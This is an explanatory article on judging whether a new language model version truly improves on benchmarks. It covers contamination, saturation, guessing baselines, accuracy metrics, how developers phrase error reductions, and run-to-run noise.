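Newer versions don't always move toward modern logic. On the English items about things that don't exist, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.5% with the modern key and 72.9% with the traditional key. The preview version of Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.0% and 98.4%, respectively. According to Zang and colleagues, earlier syllogism datasets mostly use the traditional convention without stating it. A benchmark could avoid the problem by stating its convention in the prompt or by leaving out the nine disputed forms.

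### Questions in the training data

Contamination means that benchmark items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. It's a particular problem when comparing versions because developers usually train the newer version on more recent text. If a benchmark appeared online after the old version's training ended, only the new version's training data can include it.

*CoEval* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorize 200 public science questions. The model then scored 100% on them, while the much stronger GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, GPT-4o mini led by 81% to 74%. Deliberate memorization is an extreme case, and ordinary training would usually inflate scores less.

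A question can also leak without appearing word for word. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) gives the example of a private genomics test based on published case reports. The questions are new, but a model may recall the answers from reports in its training data. If the developer keeps that data secret, outsiders can't search it for the questions or their sources. The paper therefore says the honest entry for such models is often "unknown".

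What outsiders can do is compare the gain on public items with the gain on fresh items of the same kind:

excess gain on public items = (new − old on public items) − (new − old on fresh items)

If a new version gains two points on the public items but only half a point on the fresh ones, the extra 1.5 points may come from familiarity with the public items. Slightly harder fresh items should lower both versions' scores, so the comparison can still be valid unless the added difficulty affects one version more than the other.

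In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) created new items on a large scale. A language model turned each mathematics problem into a template with slots for the numbers, a program that chose suitable numbers, and another program that computed the answer. For a subtraction problem, the programs might change "5 apples, 2 given away" to "31 apples, 12 given away" and compute the new answer, 19. Experts accepted all 220 of the competition-level items they checked.

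The researchers then tested 16 models on public problems and fresh variants from four sources. AIME is an American high school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers rather than labels. Beyond-AIME is about as hard but less widely circulated. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems.

| | Average score, public problems | Average score, fresh variants |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% |
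| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% |
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% |

Every model did worse on the fresh AIME 2024 variants. Scores changed little on Beyond-AIME, which suggests that rewriting alone doesn't make hard problems much harder. The drop was twice as large for AIME 2024 as for AIME 2025, which had been public for less time. Familiarity with the public problems is therefore the most likely explanation. GPT-5 wrote the variants and was one of the models tested, but AIME 2024 scores fell by similar amounts when Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them.

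The scores for individual models show how familiarity affected gains between versions on AIME 2024:

| | Public problems | Fresh variants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 90.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 92.0% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 81.3% |

GPT-5.1 gained two points over GPT-5 on the public problems (three more correct answers in 150 attempts) and less than one on the fresh variants (two more in 300). These differences are too small to show that the gain mostly disappears on new questions. Gemini gained six points on the public problems and eight on the variants. All four models scored 13 to 17 points lower on the variants, so familiarity with the public problems seems to have raised both versions in each family by similar amounts and had little effect on the difference between them. It would have a larger effect if only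 the newer version had been trained after the problems came out.

This method can detect familiarity in a closed model but cannot prove where that familiarity came from. Cheng and colleagues say confirming contamination would require the training data. They propose running the same test on an older problem set and on one published after every model's training had ended. The drop should appear only on the older set if familiarity causes it.

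### Rewording and its limits

Changing the numbers in the flask question works well because a different number of moles gives a different pressure, so a remembered answer no longer helps. Many law and biology questions contain no numbers to change. Testers can reword them, but the correct answer stays the same, so a model that remembers it may still recognize the question.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, measured how much contamination a test with reworded questions would miss. They trained four models on the public wording of 100 GSM8K items. Compared with items the models hadn't seen, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on new wordings of the same questions. Comparing original and reworded items would detect only the six-point difference. They estimate that this test misses 76% of the effect (interval 50% to 113%).

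They also audited five freely downloadable models on GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark, and found no clear advantage for the public wording. Given the results of their own experiment, this is only weak evidence that the models had never seen the questions.

Researchers disagree about how often contamination changes which model scores higher. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) analyzed 47 public models and found that contamination raised most of their scores by similar amounts. *GIM* (2026) compared 615 public items with 205 private ones and found no systematic advantage on the public items in any of 47 model configurations.

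*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reached a different conclusion with forecasting questions, such as whether an event will happen by a given date. Models were more accurate on events settled before their training ended, by 5 points for GPT-5.4 Mini and 26 for Claude Sonnet. The ranking on all 208 questions also correlated only moderately (0.53) with the ranking on 94 clean questions.

The disagreement may arise because the models in the forecasting study had different training dates, so some could have been trained on more of the outcomes than others. Two versions of a commercial model often differ in the same way. So a general finding that contamination is even across models doesn't show that it is even between two particular versions.

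### NIST's blind tests

Keeping the items secret avoids much of the problem. In July, NIST (2026) announced a blind-data program that does this, called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Participation is voluntary, so NIST tests the models that providers submit.

The program is still small. It launched with three tests and results from one model, according to its NIST road map. All three tests use images. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), 10,000 on reviewing human genetic variants and 3,000 on recognizing public safety events. NIST plans to add language tasks and to publish a measure of uncertainty with each score.

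AITE can't yet show whether a new version of GPT, Claude or Gemini reasons better about text. Even once it has suitable tasks, secrecy won't make its scores apply more widely. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, but say some generalization may become possible once the program has many more of them.

### Scores near the top

Even a secret benchmark with a perfect answer key becomes less useful as models approach 100%, because they have less room to improve. On 500 items, halving the number of errors adds 100 correct answers for a version that scores 60%, but only ten for one that scores 96%.

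When two versions score near the top, both answer most items correctly, and those items add nothing to the difference between their scores. The few that remain are often the most difficult or the most badly written, so errors in the answer key have more influence on the result. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score too near the top for it to distinguish between them.

Deveci and Ataman used a looser definition in their November 2025 survey of 52 benchmarks, counting a benchmark as saturated once a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had scored at least 80%. By that standard, 27 were saturated. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and only two from before 2023. Some of the 27 may have remained useful, because a score of 80% leaves plenty of room to measure progress.

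The survey also found that developers tend to report a benchmark less often, or drop it, once their models do well on it. This is reasonable because a test that every model passes is of little use for identifying the best one. But it makes progress over several versions harder to follow, since early versions may have scores only on old benchmarks and later versions only on new ones.

GPQA Diamond has now reached this stage. Vals AI has archived its GPQA Diamond leaderboard and no longer runs the benchmark on new models. As of September 1, 2026, the top three scores on that leaderboard were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, a range of about 1.5 questions out of 198. LabIndex reports that the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.1% in June results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The two testers' scores for this model differ by more than the first- and third-place scores at Vals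 AI.

GPT-6 Astra has since reached 96.3% on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page. It scored slightly lower, at 96.1%, with its maximum effort setting. A score of 96.3% means about seven misses, so the model gave the key's answer on more than half of the 16 items that Epoch AI thought might be invalid. Perhaps some of those items are sound, or the key's answer is still the best guess when a question is unclear. The model may also be reproducing some of the key's mistakes. We can't tell which from the score alone, so it's hard to know what a further gain of one or two items would mean.

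Even on a saturated benchmark, some of the remaining errors can be real mistakes by the models. In the sample of 300 GSM8K problems that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned, models made an average of 10.1 errors before cleaning and 5.2 after. About half of the apparent errors were therefore real mistakes on grade-school problems. Cleaning an old benchmark can reveal these mistakes, though there may be too few to distinguish two good versions.

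Harder questions can separate models that score about the same on an older test. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the top four models were within 1.4 points of each other on 14 problems from one of the two 2024 AIME papers. The researchers then had GPT-5 write up to five harder versions of each problem and choose the one it judged hardest. On the chosen versions, no model scored above 79%, and the top four were spread over 11.5 points. However, the harder set still has only 14 questions, one for each original.

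Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated" and argues that the usual approach to reasoning benchmarks no longer works. These benchmarks use text-only questions that are easy to grade, take an expert at most several hours, and are easier for experts than for AI. The article recommends giving up at least one of these features. Epoch AI's staff tried adding images by laying out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asking models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models scored around 40%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The test is as easy to mark as a multiple-choice exam because each answer is a step number.

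## Baselines and ways to state a gain

A score of 40% is worse than random guessing on a benchmark with two labels, but four times the guessing rate on one with ten. Interpreting a score therefore requires a baseline, such as random guessing, an earlier version of the model, a competing model or human performance. Each baseline supports a different claim. For example, a model that beats random guessing is using some information in the items, but it may still be far worse than the version it replaces.

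### Guessing and answering blind

Someone who picks one of m labels at random gets 1/m of the items right on average, whatever the mix of labels in the answer key. That is 50% on Formal Fallacies, 33.3% on FOLIO and 25% on GPQA Diamond. All-or-nothing scoring can make the rate much lower. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a set of 350 virology questions, each with four to ten statements. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024.

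Always giving the most common label also takes no reasoning. If 70% of the arguments in a benchmark are invalid, a model that answers "invalid" every time scores 70%. A version that scores 72% is therefore 22 points above random guessing but only two points above this strategy.

In multiple-choice tests, a system can get some answers right from the options alone. Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured this on 3,842 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Random guessing would score 25.04%, because 20 of the questions have three options and the rest have four. Picking whichever option had most often been correct in the training data, without using the question, scored 28.09%. The first systems that Mantha trained on top of small language models scored about 33%, which is eight points above random guessing but only five above the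 options-only rule.

As a further check, Mantha paired questions with the options from other questions. Accuracy fell to chance, which is good evidence that the systems were using the questions. Testers of commercial models can run a similar check by sending both versions the options without the questions. If the new version gains two points both with and without the questions, its improvement probably has little to do with reasoning.

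### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In July 2023, three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognizing prime numbers. They asked the March and June snapshots to think step by step about whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Some news reports concluded that ChatGPT was getting stupider, but James Zou, one of the researchers, told the magazine that it was very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse.

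All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero, even if neither could tell a prime from any other number.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, therefore tested the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were "equally awful" at the task and that only their default guess had changed.

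Their explanation relies on a distinction between capability, which is what a model can do given a suitable prompt, and behavior, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models get most of their capabilities from a long and expensive first stage of training. Developers then regularly adjust the models' behavior through fine-tuning, which is cheaper. A test containing only primes can't distinguish a lost capability from a new tendency to answer "no".

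The researchers revised their study in October. In the new version, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, added 500 composite numbers drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000:

| | Primes correct (of 500) | Composites correct (of 500) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 488 | 352 | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 12 | 499 | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 74 | 422 | 49.6% |
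| GPT-3.5, June | 434 | 328 | 76.2% |

The June version of GPT-4 called 987 of the 1,000 numbers composite, so Narayanan and Kapoor were right that it nearly always gave that answer. But the March version did better than always guessing "prime", since it gave that answer for 488 of the primes and only 147 of the composites. With this prompt, GPT-4 had become worse at telling primes from composites.

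The two teams probably reached different conclusions about the March version because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor chose products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so there were no easy cases. Among all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as the March version of GPT-4. The matching score doesn't prove that GPT-4 used this rule, but some of its replies are consistent with it. It correctly said that 16,450 is not prime because it is even, and wrongly said that 4,323 is not divisible by 3.

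The biggest change in GPT-4 between March and June was that it largely stopped writing out steps. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four. When Chen and colleagues left out the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so the gap between them fell from 33 points to about 9.

The same pattern appeared on a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if you eventually reach 1 by repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. With the step-by-step instruction, accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without the instruction, it was 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. A habit of saying yes or no can't explain the March score, because the answers are counts. The June version usually answered "1", which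 was correct about a third of the time, so its score was close to the baseline of always giving the most common answer.

The revised study is good evidence that the June version had stopped following an instruction that helped the March version a great deal. It doesn't show whether a different prompt could have restored the old performance. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this possibility may be little comfort to someone whose prompt has stopped working.

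The study's programming test had a similar problem. The researchers first checked only whether the model's reply would run unedited. Across 50 problems, the share of replies that ran fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, success rose from 52% to 70%.

### When one label is much commoner

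Accuracy can mislead even when a benchmark includes both labels. Suppose a benchmark has 80 valid arguments and 20 invalid ones. The old version calls every argument valid, while the new version correctly labels 60 of the valid arguments and 17 of the invalid ones. The old version has the higher accuracy, 80% to 77%, even though only the new version distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones at all.

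| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 77% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| F1 for "valid" | 88.9% | 83.9% |
| F1 for "invalid" | 0% | 59.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.45 |

The old version has the higher accuracy, though it can't recognize a bad argument at all.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each label. The new version correctly classifies 75% of the valid arguments and 85% of the invalid ones, so its balanced accuracy is 80%. The measure is easy to understand and doesn't reward favoring the more common label. But each invalid argument here counts four times as much as a valid one, so a few lucky guesses or faulty items among the invalid arguments can change the score a lot.

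F1 describes performance on one label. It combines precision, the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct, with recall, the share of items with that label that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The new version answered "invalid" 37 times and was right 17 times, a precision of 45.9%. Its recall was 85%, which gives an F1 of 59.6% for that label. F1 for "invalid" suits a tester who mainly wants to find flawed arguments, but the old version has the higher F1 for "valid". Macro-F1, the average over both labels, is 44.4% for the old version and 71.8% for the new one.

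Cohen's kappa compares accuracy with the agreement to expect by chance from a model that uses each label as often as this one does:

kappa = (accuracy − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The new version answers "valid" 63% of the time and "invalid" 37% of the time. If it assigned those answers at random, it would match the key on 57.8% of the items (0.63 × 0.80 + 0.37 × 0.20). Its kappa is therefore (0.77 − 0.578) ÷ (1 − 0.578), or 0.45. The old version's expected agreement by chance is 80%, the same as its accuracy, so its kappa is zero.

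Kappa would have revealed the flaw in the original prime-number test, where every correct answer was "yes". On such a test, a model's accuracy and its expected agreement both equal the share of items on which it says "yes", so both versions of GPT-4 would have had a kappa of zero, despite scores of 97.6% and 2.4%. On the revised test, kappa falls from 0.68 in March to 0.02 in June.

However, kappas from benchmarks with different mixes of labels aren't comparable. If the new version in the example kept its success rates of 75% and 85% on a benchmark with equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, its kappa would rise from 0.45 to 0.60, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 80%.

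### The best of several guessers

Random guessing is too weak a baseline for a tester who tries many prompts and reports the best score. Even if the model only guesses, one of the prompts is likely to do better than average. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers:

expected best accuracy = (1/n) × the sum, for k from 0 to n, of k × [F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t]

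Here n is the number of items and F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets k or fewer right. All t guessers get k or fewer right with probability F(k)^t. Subtracting the probability that they all get k − 1 or fewer leaves the probability that the best one gets exactly k.

For example, if two guessers each answer two yes-or-no items, the probability F(k) that a single guesser gets at most k right is 1/4 for k = 0, 3/4 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2. The better of the two scores is 0 with probability 1/16, 1 with probability 8/16 and 2 with probability 7/16. It averages 1.375 correct answers, or 68.75%, compared with 50% for a single guesser.

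The effect is smaller on larger benchmarks. On 100 two-label items, ten tries raise the baseline from 50% to 57.5%. On 1,000 items, raising it that far would take more than 10,000 tries.

Yauney and Mimno tested six freely downloadable models with about 7 billion parameters each, compressed to make the test especially challenging. They used 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, with at most 200 items per task, and tried up to 200 prompts that differed in their worked examples. Counting prompts with one, two and four examples separately, they had 288 combinations of model, task and prompt type. The best prompt beat ordinary guessing in 255 combinations but beat the best of the guessers in only 199, so 56 of the 255 apparent successes (22%) failed the stricter comparison. Twelve of those 56 came from Formal Fallacies, which was used in only 18 combinations.

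This 2024 result is for small models, and the share is lower elsewhere. When Yauney and Mimno reanalyzed another team's results for 11 models on BIG-Bench Hard tasks, with ten prompts each, only 3.3% of the successes failed to beat the stronger baseline. A current commercial model that scores 90% on four-option items is far above that baseline. The stronger baseline is still useful for new benchmarks on which every model does badly, and for small subsets of old ones. On 30 four-option physics questions, the best of ten random guessers would average about 37.5%.

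Readers need to know how many prompts the tester tried to calculate the guessing baseline for the best of several prompts. Yauney and Mimno looked at 20 papers from a 2023 conference. Three reported the best result from several prompts, and only one of those three gave the number of prompts. A tester who picks the prompt on one set of items and reports its score on another can use the ordinary guessing baseline.

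### Earlier versions, competitors and people

A comparison with the previous version supports a claim of progress if both had equally suitable settings, but there may be more than one previous version. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, the new model scores 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer. OpenAI compares this in the text with 47.3% for GPT-5.2, but the table also lists 74.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released between the two. OpenAI had earlier reported 64.7% for that model and raised the figure after introducing a setting that keeps screenshots at full resolution. GPT-5.4's gain is therefore about 28, 10 or 1 points, depending on the baseline. The largest figure is relevant to someone who had been using GPT-5.2, but it overstates what the last step in development achieved.

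A competitor's score helps a buyer choose between products, but it is poor evidence of progress because a company can stay ahead of a weak rival without improving. It also goes out of date quickly. For example, the launch table for Claude 3 Opus used a year-old score for GPT-4.

Human baselines are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.4 surpassed human performance, which it put at 72.4%, on OSWorld-Verified. The meaning of such a claim depends on who the people were, how many took part, how long they had and what they could look up. Specialists with an hour and a search engine would set a very different standard from volunteers who answer from memory in two minutes. The average person's score also differs from the best person's, and the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard were chosen using the average.

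The selection of items can distort a human score too. GPQA Diamond contains only questions that both expert reviewers got right and most skilled non-experts got wrong. Results from the same people on the 198 items would therefore overstate how well experts do on similar new questions and understate how well non-experts do. A fair comparison needs people who had no part in choosing the items. For the virology questions, SecureBio, which supplied them, recruited 36 virology experts, a small group but the relevant one for a claim about expert knowledge.

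Keller, Steed and Bergman, writing for a NIST center in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, say that many evaluations have no relevant human baseline. They also ask how to compare a model with people who are using AI. For a hospital that already gives its doctors an AI tool, the doctors' performance with the tool may be a more useful baseline than their performance without it.

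### One gain stated five ways

In the 500-item example, the old version answered 430 items correctly and the new version answered 440. There are at least five accurate ways to describe this gain. The table shows them for this example in the middle column, and also for a ten-item gain from a different starting score.

| | 50% to 52% | 86% to 88% | 96% to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 2 | 2 | 2 |
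| Increase in correct answers | 4.0% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Reduction in errors | 4.0% | 14.3% | 50.0% |
| Points gained after correction for guessing | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Odds ratio | 1.08 | 1.19 | 2.04 |

Percentage points are the best default because readers can convert them directly into numbers of items. On a 500-item benchmark, a two-point gain means ten more correct answers. But percentage points don't show how much room for improvement there was. A two-point gain removes 4% of the errors at the low end of this table and half of them at the high end.

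The percentage increase in correct answers is the ten extra correct answers divided by the old version's 430. It suits a business that earns money for each correct answer, such as a company that sorts documents for a fee. At low scores it makes small gains look large. For example, a rise from 2% to 4% is "100% more correct answers". It's also easy to confuse with a gain in percentage points.

The reduction in errors is the ten fewer mistakes divided by the old version's 70, or 14.3%. If a person has to find and fix every mistake, repair work falls by roughly the same percentage. The figure doesn't show how rare errors were to begin with. A rise in accuracy from 99.8% to 99.9% halves the errors but changes one answer in a thousand. Faulty answer keys also affect the figure strongly. If 15 of the items marked wrong for both versions have wrong labels in the key, the real errors fell from 55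 to 45, a reduction of 18%.

Correction for guessing puts random guessing at zero and a perfect score at 100%:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate)

Correcting for guessing on a four-option test changes 86% to 81.3% and 88% to 84.0%, a gain of 2.7 points. The correction helps compare benchmarks with different numbers of labels, since the same two-point gain becomes 4.0 points on a two-label test and 2.2 on a ten-label one. But it assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer guesses evenly among all the options. Real models can often rule out one or two options, or they favor a particular letter. The reduction in errors stays at 14.3%, because the correction increases both error rates by the same factor.

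The odds of a correct answer are the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones. They rise from 430/70, or 6.14, to 440/60, or 7.33, a ratio of 1.19. Statisticians like this measure partly because it treats successes and failures alike. It also accounts for how little room for improvement remains as accuracy nears 100%. The same ratio corresponds to a rise from 50% to 54.4%, or from 98% to 98.3%. But few people think in odds, and many would read 1.19 as 19% more correct answers when the true increase is 2.3%.

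None of these descriptions makes the gain of ten items any less likely to be a matter of chance.

stephantul, in *Rethinking evaluation and relative performance*, argues that people should think about errors, because a classifier with 90% accuracy makes half as many mistakes as one with 80%. The same blog post concedes that a relative figure isn't enough. Cutting the error rate from 80% to 40% transforms a product, while cutting it from 2% to 1% is much less noticeable, yet both are reductions of half. stephantul therefore recommends reporting the original scores, the relative change, and the change relative to a simple baseline.

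The original scores matter most. The phrase "14.3% fewer errors" accurately describes a rise from 86% to 88%, from 30% to 40%, or from 99.3% to 99.4%. Readers who have both scores can calculate any of the five figures themselves.

### Developers' claims of fewer errors

Developers often quote relative reductions in factual errors. These claims usually concern open answers rather than fixed labels, but the arithmetic is the same.

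In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking, and labelled the figure as relative. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, the share of responses with at least one error fell from 8.8% to 6.2%. That is an absolute gain of 2.6 percentage points, or a 2.9% relative increase in the share of responses without errors. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "30%" will probably imagine a larger improvement.

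OpenAI says the prompts were representative of real ChatGPT conversations, which makes the rates meaningful for ordinary users. However, the models ran at maximum reasoning effort with web search on, and many users would have had less favorable settings. Other AI models checked the responses, and they could have missed errors or reported errors that weren't there.

OpenAI's March 2026 figures for GPT-5.4 are harder to interpret. The company reported that individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's and full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error, but it gave no starting rates. Readers cannot take 18% off the earlier 6.2% either, because this test used different prompts, on which users had flagged factual errors. If those users had been talking to older models, as seems likely, the selection also favors the new version, because the older models were known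 to fail on those prompts.

The gap between 33% and 18% may help indicate the missing rates. Suppose each response contains 20 claims and errors occur independently. If the share of false claims falls from 0.3% to 0.2%, the share of responses with an error also falls by about a third, because hardly any response has more than one error. If false claims fall from 7.5% to 5%, responses with an error fall only from 79% to 64%, a 19% reduction, because many responses that lose one error still have another. OpenAI's two figures look more like the second case, so errors were probably common on these prompts, though they may not have been independent.

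In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reported even larger reductions. On financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with a factual error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, so a 68% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 16% or from 5% to 1.6%. According to the system card, a technical report published the same day, OpenAI chose difficult prompts that were especially likely to produce errors, so the rates don't describe typical use. The card also covers two sets of prompts that the announcement left out. Sol's reduction was roughly 60% on all three sets, but Luna's was only about 30% on the two additional ones.

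A relative figure can be a poor guide to how many answers changed. GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on GPQA Diamond and GPT-5.2 scored 92.4%. OpenAI could accurately have advertised this as 5% fewer errors, but the difference is less than one question out of 198.

### Equal gains and equal progress

Two gains of the same size may not represent the same amount of progress, even when the reader can see both scores. Somebody chose the tasks in most benchmarks, and that choice determines how many points a given improvement adds to the score.

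Suppose that three successive versions of a model can handle arguments of up to two, three and four steps. They take two benchmarks, each with 100 items:

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step items | 20 | 20 |
| Three-step items | 60 | 20 |
| Four-step items | 20 | 60 |
| **First version's score** | 20% | 20% |
| **Second version's score** | 80% | 40% |
| **Third version's score** | 100% | 100% |

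On benchmark A, progress seems to slow down, with a gain of 60 points followed by one of 20. On benchmark B, it seems to speed up, even though the versions are the same and each can handle one more step than the last. Both benchmarks rank the versions correctly, but neither can show whether the second improvement was larger than the first. Error reductions or odds ratios wouldn't help, because they are calculated from the same scores and contain no information about how the author chose the items.

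Critics of progress charts conclude that people shouldn't infer much from the slope of a line of benchmark scores, or treat 50% as halfway to mastery. A sudden jump may come from a broad improvement in reasoning or from one new skill that lets the model answer 60 similar questions. Even the ranking of two models can be uncertain if one does better on the easy items and the other on the hard ones.

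A gain in points has a clear meaning when the benchmark samples from the questions a user actually asks. If 60% of a company's questions need three steps, the second version answers 60 more of every 100 questions correctly, and the company doesn't need to know how much "ability" that represents. GPQA Diamond's questions were selected for being hard for non-experts, so a gain of two points there doesn't translate into two more correct answers per hundred in anyone's daily work.

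Another approach is to measure something with its own units, such as how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks a model can complete. An hour means the same thing whichever tasks the author picks, although a model's limit may still vary between kinds of task. These measurements cost more than scoring multiple-choice answers against a key, because skilled people have to do the tasks first.

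## Telling a small difference from chance

A ten-item gain on 500 items can arise by chance. Other questions of the same kind might have favored the old version, or the models might have answered differently on a second run. In plain terms, these are item noise and run-to-run noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls them data noise and prediction noise.

Each can exist without the other. A model that always gets the same 430 items right and the same 70 wrong has no run-to-run noise, but its score depends on which questions the authors happened to write. A model with an 86% chance on every single item has no item noise, because any 500 items suit it equally well, but its score moves by a point or two from run to run. Real models fall somewhere in between, and the two kinds of noise add up:

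total variance = item variance + run-to-run variance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A benchmark score's variance comes partly from the choice of test items and partly from randomness in the model's answers to the same item. Testing more items reduces both parts, whereas repeating the same items reduces only the second.

### Variation at temperature zero

A language model generates text one token at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random. Lowering the temperature makes the draw favor the most likely tokens more. At temperature zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply.

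A hosted model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even when it is set to always pick the highest-scoring token. The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result back to 100, and the second 0.4 is lost in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model keeps more digits than this, but it adds huge quantities of numbers, and a tiny difference can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores it picks. The reasoning after that token may then differ and lead to a different label.

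The order of the additions changes because a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up the sums. Horace He gave this explanation in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he attributes the variation mainly to changes in server load, which change the batch size. A model's answer to a question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

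He's team also wrote code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The code slows the main calculations by about 20%, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), and only the company running the server can install it. Customers can sometimes set a seed, a number that makes a program repeat the same random draws. But Hydari and Iqbal point out in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) that a seed usually can't remove variation that comes from the server.

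Estimates of how much results change between runs vary a lot. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight tasks, with settings that should have made the answers repeatable. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave the same accuracy every time on all eight tasks. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports a much smaller figure. GPT-4.1 mini answered 902 grade-school mathematics problems twice at temperature zero, and 1.0% of the results, or about nine problems, changed. Such changes went in both directions about equally often, so most cancelled out in the average.

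Longer replies are more likely to diverge between runs because each token is another chance to do so, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) confirms that models with shorter answers are less affected. A one-word "valid" is therefore less likely to diverge than 2,000 tokens of reasoning followed by "valid".

Some reasoning models can't be run at temperature zero. The GPT-5 models in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automatic grading, accept no temperature below 1. The researchers had models grade the same 23 students' work five times. GPT-4.1, which does accept zero, gave 65.2% of the students the same score all five times, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.

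Scores on fixed labels are steadier than that. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports five runs for each combination of model and prompt. The best and worst runs differed by 0.2 points for the steadiest combination, which used Gemini 3 Flash, and by 1.6 points for the least steady, which used GPT-5 mini. Two runs of the same model can therefore differ by nearly as much as the two versions in the 500-item example.

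### Accuracy on these items and on items like them

Whether item noise matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 22 leading models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and a multilingual version of MMLU. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar items.

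Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions and never change their answers. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52. The second model is certainly better on these 100 questions. But a model that knows half the answers in a subject will typically score about five above or below 50 on a new set of 100, so a lead of two is almost no evidence of which model would score higher on that set.

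NIST notes that two models on GPQA Diamond may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Only run-to-run noise affects benchmark accuracy, so enough runs will measure it to any desired precision. Item noise also affects generalized accuracy, which therefore always has a wider interval. Someone choosing a model for future questions needs to compare generalized accuracy.

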